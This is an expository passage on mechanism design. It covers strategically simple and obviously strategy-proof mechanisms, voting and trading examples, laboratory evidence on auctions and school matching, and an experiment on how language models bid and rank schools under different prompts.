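### Choosing a mechanism for the others

The simplest case is a mechanism in which the same person is a local dictator for every set of rankings. Börgers and Li call these mechanisms type 1 and prove that they are equivalent to delegation, in which one participant chooses from a list of dominant-strategy mechanisms and the others then play the one chosen. Only the person who chooses needs a first-order belief.

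Delegation gets around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem without giving anyone complete control. For example, a committee's chairperson could choose two of three options and let the other members decide between them by majority vote. Each member's dominant strategy is then to vote for the one they prefer.

Suppose the chairperson values option a at 1, b at 0.6 and c at 0. She thinks a majority would choose a over b with probability 0.3, and a over c with probability 0.9. Putting a against b is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, while putting a against c is worth 0.9. She should put a against c, even though she likes c least. If she thought a would beat c with probability only 0.6, she should put it against b. To choose, she needs beliefs about the members' rankings, but not about what the members believe about her or each other.

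In a type 2 mechanism, nobody is a local dictator for every set of rankings. Börgers and Li prove that no such mechanism exists for trade between one buyer and one seller if trade is voluntary and the richness condition holds. The strategically simple trading mechanisms are therefore those in which one trader either refuses to trade or proposes a price from a list, and the other accepts or rejects it. The designer decides only who proposes and which prices are on the list. A posted price is a list with one entry, and a price cap is a list that stops at the cap.

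Letting the first trader offer several prices at once would add nothing, because the second trader would always choose the lowest if buying and the highest if selling. A designer who wants both traders to influence the price has to accept that higher-order beliefs may matter.

### A voting rule that treats two people equally

With two voters and three options, no type 1 or dominant-strategy mechanism treats both voters equally. Börgers and Li show that exactly two type 2 mechanisms exist in this case, apart from relabelling the voters and options, and one of them treats the voters equally.

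Option a is the default. Each voter can vote for a, or cast a strong or weak vote for b or c. The table shows the winner for each pair of votes.

| | a | b, strong | b, weak | c, strong | c, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | a | a | a | a | a |
| **b, strong** | a | b | b | a | b |
| **b, weak** | a | b | b | c | b |
| **c, strong** | a | a | c | c | c |
| **c, weak** | a | b | b | c | c |

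Either voter can insist on the default. If one votes for b and the other for c, a strong vote beats a weak one, two strong votes lead to the default, and two weak votes lead to b.

Most voters have a dominant strategy. Anyone who likes the default, a, best should vote for it. Someone who ranks the options b, a, c should cast a strong vote for b, because they prefer the default to c. Someone with the ranking b, c, a should cast a weak vote for b, because they prefer c to the default. With the ranking c, a, b, a strong vote for c is best.

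Only a voter with the ranking c, b, a has to think about the other voter. Suppose Ann has this ranking and values c at 1, b at 0.4 and a at 0. If Bob casts a weak vote for b, a strong vote for c gives her c, worth 1. If he casts a strong vote for b, her strong vote leads to the default, worth 0. A weak vote for c leads to b in both cases, worth 0.4. If Bob votes for a or c, the strength of her vote makes no difference.

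Ann should therefore cast a strong vote if she thinks that Bob, when he likes b best, is equally likely to rank a or c second, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. She doesn't need to know what he believes, because a voter who likes b best has a dominant strategy. If Bob ranks the options b, a, c, Ann decides between a and b, which makes her the local dictator. Bob would be the local dictator if they swapped preferences.

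This rule can produce better compromises than dictatorship. If one voter ranks the options b, a, c and the other c, a, b, both get their second choice, whereas under dictatorship one of them would get their last choice. Börgers and Li calculate that if all utility functions and first-order beliefs are equally likely, the rule does better than dictatorship on average, whether the designer cares about total utility or about the less satisfied voter.

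The rule can also choose the default when both voters prefer b. This happens if Ann casts her strong vote for c and Bob turns out to rank the options b, a, c. Börgers and Li consider this loss small because they expect Ann to take the risk only if b is worth almost as little to her as the default. But in our example she takes it when b is worth 0.4. If she were 90 per cent sure that Bob ranks c second when he likes b best, she would take it even if b were worth 0.8. The average loss would then be limited because a bad outcome is unlikely, not because b is worth little to her.

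### What participants still have to believe

The proposer in a strategically simple trade must be certain that the other trader is rational. Under a price cap, the buyer needs only first-order rationality, but the seller needs second-order rationality, which 71 per cent of Kneeland's participants showed. Some sellers may also have good reason to doubt that the buyer is rational, since buyers in Fehr and colleagues' experiment often gave up money to punish a seller.

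But small doubts do little harm under a price cap. Suppose the seller with cost 20 faces a buyer who rejects any offer that gains him less than 10. Her best ask falls from 60 to 55. If she asks for 60 anyway, her expected gain is 12, compared with 12.25 if she asks for 55. In the email game, by contrast, slight doubts at each step can prevent any attack.

First-order beliefs can be wrong too. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 70, while the seller still thinks it could be as high as 100. She asks for 60 and sells one time in seven, whereas an ask of 45 would sell more than a third of the time. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) contrasts Börgers and Li's assumption of precise first-order beliefs with a setting where bidders learn only roughly what to expect.

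Börgers and Li also leave out other kinds of difficulty. A mechanism can be strategically simple even if it has a huge number of strategies, complicated rules or an optimal choice that takes a computer to find. They expect only that a designer can explain the reasoning simply and persuasively, not that participants will see the best strategy at once, which is closer to the aim of obvious strategy-proofness. They suggest testing this by comparing how well people follow such explanations in different mechanisms.

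Even irrelevant beliefs can distract people or machines that think about them. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests this with language models in auctions and in deferred acceptance, a matching procedure in which ranking honestly is a dominant strategy for applicants. Prompting models to consider what the others would do generally made their play worse, and in deferred acceptance it raised the average error from 4.2 to 5.1 per cent. Asking models instead what the others expected them to do raised the error to 9.1 per cent. A designer who wants participants to ignore higher-order beliefs should probably not ask about them.

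Another gap concerns people who take part in many similar mechanisms. In *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, Feffer and Tokarski (2026) ask when someone who understands one mechanism can apply that knowledge to another. Their example is medical suppliers in Chile, who may bid in hundreds of hospital auctions with different scoring rules. A first-price auction isn't strategically simple, but a bidder who knows how to bid with one reserve price can adapt the same reasoning to a different one. Experience with related mechanisms may therefore offset some of the difficulty of any one of them.

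### Allowing a second layer of belief

Börgers and Li admit that stopping at first-order beliefs is "somewhat arbitrary". They suggest a stricter version in which participants trust others to use a dominant strategy if they have one, but assume nothing about what they do otherwise. This version keeps every type 1 mechanism and excludes type 2 mechanisms such as the voting rule above, where Ann and Bob may both lack a dominant strategy.

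A designer could also allow second-order beliefs to matter, but not higher-order ones. This would presumably admit more mechanisms, but it would require third-order rationality, which fewer than half of Kneeland's participants showed. Börgers and Li leave open how to describe such mechanisms, and one of their examples shows why this is hard.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla have four options, a, b, c and d, and take turns removing one. The last option left wins. Carla moves last and removes whichever of the two remaining options she likes less. Bob seems to need only a first-order belief about Carla's ranking, and Ann a second-order belief about Bob's beliefs.

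But Bob can also learn from Ann's move. Suppose she dislikes c and d equally and knows Carla well. If she removes d, she probably thought Carla was more likely to choose d than c. Bob wants a to win, so he might now leave c in as a weak rival and remove b. Whether he should depends on what he thinks Ann believes about Carla's tastes, which is a second-order belief.

Ann in turn has to consider how Bob will interpret her move, so she needs a third-order belief. She may need beliefs of even higher order, because Bob's interpretation depends on how he thinks Ann chose, and that may depend on what she expected him to infer.

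## Whether people play simple mechanisms as intended, and what simplicity costs

People make mistakes even in mechanisms where they don't need to predict what others will do. In a second-price auction, bidding what the object is worth to you is a dominant strategy, so a bidder needs no beliefs about anyone else. Yet when John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran such auctions in a laboratory in 1987, people often bid more than their value. In ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, they dropped out close to their value. The difference is puzzling because the two formats are almost the same game. A sealed bid of $10 has the same effect as a plan to quit at $10, and the winner pays the second-highest bid or quitting price.

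Similar mistakes occur in deferred acceptance, the matching procedure in which an honest ranking is a dominant strategy for applicants. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice until there are no more rejections. Alex Rees-Jones found in 2018 that some applicants for American medical residencies misrepresented their preferences, although the procedure was well known and the stakes were high. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) also cites low rates of honest ranking in a school-choice experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez.

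### What an ascending auction makes obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains the difference between the auctions by what a bidder has to work out. Suppose an object is worth $10 to a bidder who is thinking of bidding $11. To see that this is a mistake, she has to compare the two bids case by case:

- If the highest rival bid is below $10, both bids win at the same price.
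- If it is above $11, both bids lose.
- If it is between $10 and $11, a bid of $11 wins at a loss, while a bid of $10 avoids the loss.

This is contingent reasoning. A bidder who can't do it sees only the range of results each bid might bring. A bid of $11 might win the object for $4, and a bid of $10 might win nothing, so she can't rule out the higher bid.

In the ascending auction, she can find the right choice without comparing her choices case by case. If the price is $7, quitting gives her nothing, while staying in and quitting at $10 gives her nothing at worst, so she should stay in. Once the price is above $10, staying gives her nothing at best, so she should quit.

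Li calls a strategy S obviously dominant if, at every point where some other strategy S′ first departs from it,

best possible payoff from S′ ≤ worst possible payoff from S,

where "possible" covers everything the other participants might do from then on. A mechanism that gives everyone such a strategy is obviously strategy-proof.

Li also proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who knows only which outcomes can follow each move can be sure that it is dominant. Suppose Ann prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to D. She knows that going left leads to A or C and that going right leads to B or D, depending on what Bob does. If Bob's choice determines whether she is choosing between A and B or between C and D, left is always better. But if it determines whether she is choosing between A and D or between C and B, right is better in the second case. Ann can't tell these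 two games apart from what she knows, so left is not obviously dominant even in the first.

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof. When the designer only has to decide who is included, such as who wins an auction, Li shows that every such mechanism is essentially an ascending auction in which each bidder may face a different price. With three or more people, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can carry out top trading cycles, a procedure for exchanging objects that people already own. Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only if the schools' priorities follow certain patterns.

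### Ranking four sums of money

Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In the auctions, they bid for money prizes worth between $10 and $130, and each student knew only what the prize was worth to them. In an unfamiliar variant, the highest bidder had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 to win, and the students learned this amount only afterwards.

In a third game, four players divided four prizes worth between nothing and $1.25, and everyone could see what each prize was worth. In one version, the players submitted rankings, and a computer went through the players in order of a priority score and gave each the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other version, they took turns picking a prize.

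| Measure | Rounds | Strategy-proof only | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Error in the unfamiliar auction | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The auction error is the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. If everyone had bid correctly, the winner of a standard auction would have earned about $4 on average, so the errors in the sealed-bid format were larger than the profit at stake. People also did better with the ascending format in the unfamiliar auction, so they can't have done better just because they had seen ascending auctions before.

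The prize game is the most striking case because players only had to put four sums of money in order, yet 29 per cent of the rankings contained a mistake. The most common mistake was to swap the two most valuable prizes, perhaps because players thought they couldn't get the best one. Swapping them can't help, because if someone else has already taken the best prize, the computer moves on to the next one on the list.

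### Which features of a simple mechanism help

In an ascending auction, unlike a sealed-bid one, bidders watch the price rise, decide live whether to stay in, and often see how many rivals remain. Of these features, only live decisions make the strategy obviously dominant. According to *Engineering Simplicity*, later experiments that separated the features found that watching the price and seeing rivals drop out both improved bidding, but live decisions added no significant benefit. Li's theory therefore identifies a format that works, but the format may work for reasons other than obvious dominance.

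Brown and colleagues tested an obviously strategy-proof mechanism outside auctions, with 160 students. Two people have to share 20 units of something, such as hours of tutoring, and each has an ideal amount. If one wants more than 10 and the other less, the uniform rule gives one of them exactly their ideal and the other the rest, whichever way is closer to an equal split. With ideals of 17 and 5, for example, they get 15 and 5. If both want more than 10 or both want less, they get 10 each. Reporting one's ideal honestly is a dominant strategy.

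Pairs who reported their ideals simultaneously reached the intended division about half the time. In the obviously strategy-proof version, the division starts at 10 each, both people choose whether to move up or down, and the division then shifts by one unit at a time until somebody stops it. Pairs reached the intended division no more often in this version, although students made the right choice at each point more often than in any other version.

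One reason is that the step-by-step version requires many choices. With ideals of 17 and 5, the pair must make eleven correct decisions to reach 15 and 5. If each decision were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 57 per cent of pairs would get there. Mistakes also matter less when reports are simultaneous. If one person reports 5, the other gets 15 by reporting anything from 15 to 20, so many students reached the right division with reports that were not their ideals. The step-by-step version often leaves no room for such harmless mistakes.

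The biggest improvement came when Brown and colleagues let both people see each other's tentative reports, and the divisions that would result, while they could still change their own. Most students then ended up with the highest payoff available to them. In theory, seeing the partner's report shouldn't matter, because an honest report is best whatever the partner does, but the students no longer had to imagine what their partner would report.

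Strategy-proof mechanisms often have equilibria in which people don't play their dominant strategies, and some of these produce the wrong outcome. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an object at 10 and 6. If the second bids 20 and the first bids 0, neither can gain by changing only their own bid, yet the object goes to the bidder who values it less. Secure implementation also requires every such equilibrium to produce the intended outcome. *Secure Implementation Experiments*, by Timothy Cason and colleagues, compared a strategy-proof mechanism that has many equilibria with one that has a single equilibrium, and found clear differences in how often people played their dominant strategies, consistent with the case for secure implementation. The results from the uniform rule suggest a qualification, because its extra equilibria helped when they led to the right division.

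### Comparing cases and predicting people

Someone who overbids in a second-price auction may have failed to compare the possible outcomes, without thinking about rivals at all. Someone who ranks a popular school below their true preference may have correctly predicted that many others want it, but failed to see that this shouldn't affect their ranking. Both errors come from not recognising the dominant strategy, but only the second involves reasoning about others. In a double auction, someone may understand the rules perfectly and still lose money because they misjudged the other trader.

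Removing the need for beliefs prevents only the third of these errors. Even Börgers and Li's strategically simple mechanisms, in which people need no more than first-order beliefs and certainty that others are rational, can require contingent reasoning. In their voting rule with strong and weak votes, a voter who ranks the options b, a, c has a dominant strategy, a strong vote for b. But depending on the other person's vote, a strong vote can lead to a and a weak vote can lead to b, so the strategy isn't obviously dominant. To see that it is dominant, the voter has to check the other person's possible votes one at a time.

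Under a price cap, the buyer's choice is about as obvious as possible, but the seller has to make a prediction and do some arithmetic.

One of Brown and colleagues' mechanisms tests strategic simplicity fairly directly, although they didn't design it for that purpose. In it, one person reports first under the uniform rule, and the second sees that report before responding. The first report in effect gives the second person a menu of divisions, and they can pick the best one without any beliefs about the first. The first person has no dominant strategy, but should report honestly if they trust the second to choose sensibly. Börgers and Li's delegation mechanisms have the same structure.

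Brown and colleagues report that the sequential mechanism did modestly better than simultaneous reports, even though it isn't strategy-proof. People who reported first behaved much like those who reported simultaneously, and people who reported second made good use of what they had seen. In this case, replacing a dominant strategy with the need to trust one other person did no harm, and making that person's choice easier helped. But the test was easy because both people knew each other's ideals. In most strategically simple mechanisms, the person who moves first also has to estimate what the other wants.

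### Language models in auctions and matching

*Engineering Simplicity* varied these demands separately for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each model bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49, and ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. The rules stayed the same while the prompts suggested different ways of thinking. One prompt set out what would happen if the model won or lost, or if a school accepted or rejected it. Another explained why honesty is safe, for example because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays.

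| Added to the prompt | Average bid minus value | Average size of bid error | School pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$2.67 | $3.2 | 4.2% |
| What will the others do? | −$3.04 | $3.9 | 5.1% |
| What do the others expect you to do? | −$3.47 | $3.9 | 9.1% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out | −$1.13 | $1.3 | 1.7% |
| Why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | $2.0 | 0.2% |

Unlike people, the models bid too little. Help with contingent reasoning made them more accurate, while questions about other participants generally made them less accurate. Gemini was the exception, as its average bid barely changed when it was asked about the others' beliefs, and its rankings improved slightly. Gemma did worst, and its ranking errors rose from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent when it was asked what the others expected of it.

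The auction evidence on second-order beliefs is weaker than the averages suggest. After the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tried, the increase in errors was statistically significant for the question about what others would do, but not for the one about what others expected. The increase seems to come from inviting a forecast rather than from mentioning other people's rationality. A prompt that told the models that rational bidders would all reach the same conclusion reduced the average error from $3.2 to $2.1, and the models wrote about their rivals less often.

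The models' written plans suggest what went wrong. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the object's value to keep a profit, which makes sense in a first-price auction. This plan appeared in 66 per cent of GPT-4o's first-price auctions, 68 per cent of its second-price ones and 60 per cent of its third-price ones, so the payment rule hardly affected it. The plan was mostly harmless in an ascending auction, where Gemma's average bid was only $0.3 below its value, compared with $5.3 below with sealed bids.

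More capable models rarely need this help. In ordinary second-price auctions, the bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. But when the winner's payment was described as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 often reasoned well but mistook the auction for a first-price auction and worked out the equilibrium for that instead. Its average error rose to $8.7.

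### When a confusing mechanism does better

A designer who uses only simple mechanisms may give up more than necessary. Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, argue that a designer may do better with a mechanism that confuses people, even without being able to predict what they will do. (This is Jiangtao Li, Börgers's co-author. Obvious strategy-proofness is the work of Shengwu Li.)

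Li and Dworczak assume that people avoid strategies they can recognise as worse than another, but make no assumption about how they choose among the rest. A mechanism is simple if this leaves everyone with one strategy, apart from ties, and complex if it leaves someone with several. Let V be the set of average payoffs that the designer might get, depending on how confused people choose. A complex mechanism strongly dominates a simple one if

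max V(simple) < min V(complex),

so that the designer gains even in the worst case. It weakly dominates the simple one if the designer never loses and may gain.

Whether a mechanism counts as simple depends on how much reasoning people can do. In their 2020 draft, Li and Dworczak show that for each of three classes of simple mechanisms, a complex mechanism can weakly dominate the best one in the class.

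| Class of simple mechanism | What participants don't need to do | Simple example | Complex mechanism that may do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | Predict others | Posted price between two traders | Price cap |
| Obviously strategy-proof | Also: compare cases | Ascending auction | Ascending auction with jump bids |
| Strongly obviously strategy-proof | Also: foresee their own later choices | Posted price for one buyer | Price that starts high and falls |

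A price cap, as we saw, never prevents a trade that the same posted price would allow. In an ascending auction with jump bids, a bidder may raise the price herself. If she values the object at 100 and the price is 40, she might jump to 80 and win, paying 80 when her last rival would have quit at 60. A bidder who can compare jumping with waiting case by case will never do this. One who can't may notice only that she could gain 20 by jumping and could gain nothing by waiting.

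The falling price lets the seller exploit buyers' lack of foresight. Suppose the seller's best posted price is 50, but she instead starts at 100 and comes down to 50 in small steps. A buyer who values the object at 90 should wait, but if he isn't sure that he will accept a later offer, he may buy at 80. This works only on buyers who can't foresee their own choices. If buyers can foresee them, the best posted price for a single buyer is generally not even weakly dominated, provided that the seller can't use a mechanism that might leave a buyer with a loss.

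### A platform that earns more however traders behave

Li and Dworczak also give an example of strong dominance. A platform earns a fee by arranging a trade between two people, either of whom may buy or sell. We multiply their numbers by 30 to avoid fractions. Ann values an asset at 0 or 20, and Bob values it at 10 or 30. Both have low values with probability 0.4, both have high values with probability 0.4, and each mixed case has probability 0.1. The buyer pays the platform a fee of 10 on top of the price.

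The best obviously strategy-proof mechanism has two steps:

1. The platform asks Ann whether she will sell at 0. If she agrees, Bob buys.
2. If she refuses, the platform asks Bob whether he will sell at 10. If he agrees, Ann buys. If he refuses, there is no trade.

Ann agrees if her value is 0, and Bob agrees if his is 10. They fail to trade only when both values are high, so the platform earns 10 with probability 0.6, or 6 on average.

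The complex mechanism adds a third step. If Bob refuses, the platform asks Ann whether she will sell at 20. A high-value Ann accepts, so high-value traders can trade too. But a low-value Ann no longer has an obvious choice at the first step. She gains nothing by selling at once, while holding out gains her 20 if Bob refuses to sell but loses her 20 if he agrees, because she then has to pay 20 for an asset she doesn't want.

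The platform doesn't need to know what she will do, because somebody trades either way and the platform earns 10. That is more than the 6 it earned before and the 8 it could earn from the best strategy-proof mechanism.

Holding out hurts Ann, however, when her value is low. Bob's value is then low too with probability 0.8, so she gets 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 20 = −12 on average. The platform gains nothing from this mistake, because it earns the same fee if she sells at once. Li and Dworczak show that the platform's guaranteed advantage disappears if the rules must ensure that nobody who plays an undominated strategy can lose by taking part.

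Their voting example involves less danger. Two voters choose among a, b and c, and the designer mainly wants to avoid giving either voter their worst option. The best obviously strategy-proof rule is dictatorship. Under the alternative rule, the first voter may pick a, pick b, or let the second voter choose between a and c. Only a first voter who ranks the options c, b, a is unsure what to do, since she must choose between getting b for certain and risking a for a chance at c. Whichever she chooses, the designer does better on average than under dictatorship.

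The price cap, the platform and this voting rule are complex only by a strict standard. In each, one person needs a first-order belief about the other, who has a dominant strategy. If Ann has a low value and knows how the traders' values are related, she can work out that she should sell at once. A designer who insists on dominant strategies in these cases gives up what they could gain from the one layer of belief that Börgers and Li allow.

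Confusing participants doesn't always guarantee a gain. In an ordinary single-object auction, for example, no complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one under fairly standard conditions on bidders' values. Jump bids may raise the seller's revenue in such an auction, but the seller can't count on them.

### Who pays for other people's mistakes

Li and Dworczak judge mechanisms by the designer's payoff, and a designer may profit from other people's confusion. In one construction, a seller offers a buyer a bet on a coin that almost always lands tails. The buyer wins a huge sum on heads and loses the same sum on tails. A buyer who considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are can't rule out accepting. The seller loses nothing if the buyer refuses, so the mechanism with the bet weakly dominates the one without it.

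Even a well-meaning designer can leave confused people worse off. In the earlier price-cap example, replacing a posted price of 80 with a cap of 80 raised the seller's expected gain from 12 to 16 if she asked for 60. If she mistakenly asks for 25, her expected gain is only 3.75. The lower price allows more trades and raises the total gain, so a designer who looks only at the total would call this an improvement. Li and Dworczak acknowledge that they leave out the mental effort and expense of taking part in a complex mechanism.

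Li gives fairness as one of several reasons for simplicity. The argument comes from 2008 work by Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez on the Boston mechanism, which Boston used to assign pupils to schools. Each school first gave places to pupils who had ranked it first, and considered others only if places remained. A family that ranked a popular school first and didn't get a place could find its second choice already full.

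Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla all prefer school x to y and y to z, and each school has one place. Ann has the highest priority at x, and Bob has priority over Carla at y. Bob's parents rank the schools honestly. Carla's parents see that she has no chance at x and put y first.

| | Ann | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | x | z | y |
| Deferred acceptance | x | y | z |

Under the Boston mechanism, Carla takes the place at y before the school considers Bob. Under deferred acceptance, Bob can still get into y on his priority after x rejects him, so Carla's parents can no longer use their understanding of the system to get her a place that would otherwise have gone to him. *Engineering Simplicity* names this protection for rejected students as a key argument for Boston's switch to deferred acceptance.

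This protection depends on families knowing that they can safely be honest. If Bob's parents assume that y is out of reach and put z first, he ends up at z under either procedure, and Carla gets y. So a school district that adopts deferred acceptance for fairness also has to convince parents that a rejection from one school won't hurt their child's chances at the next.
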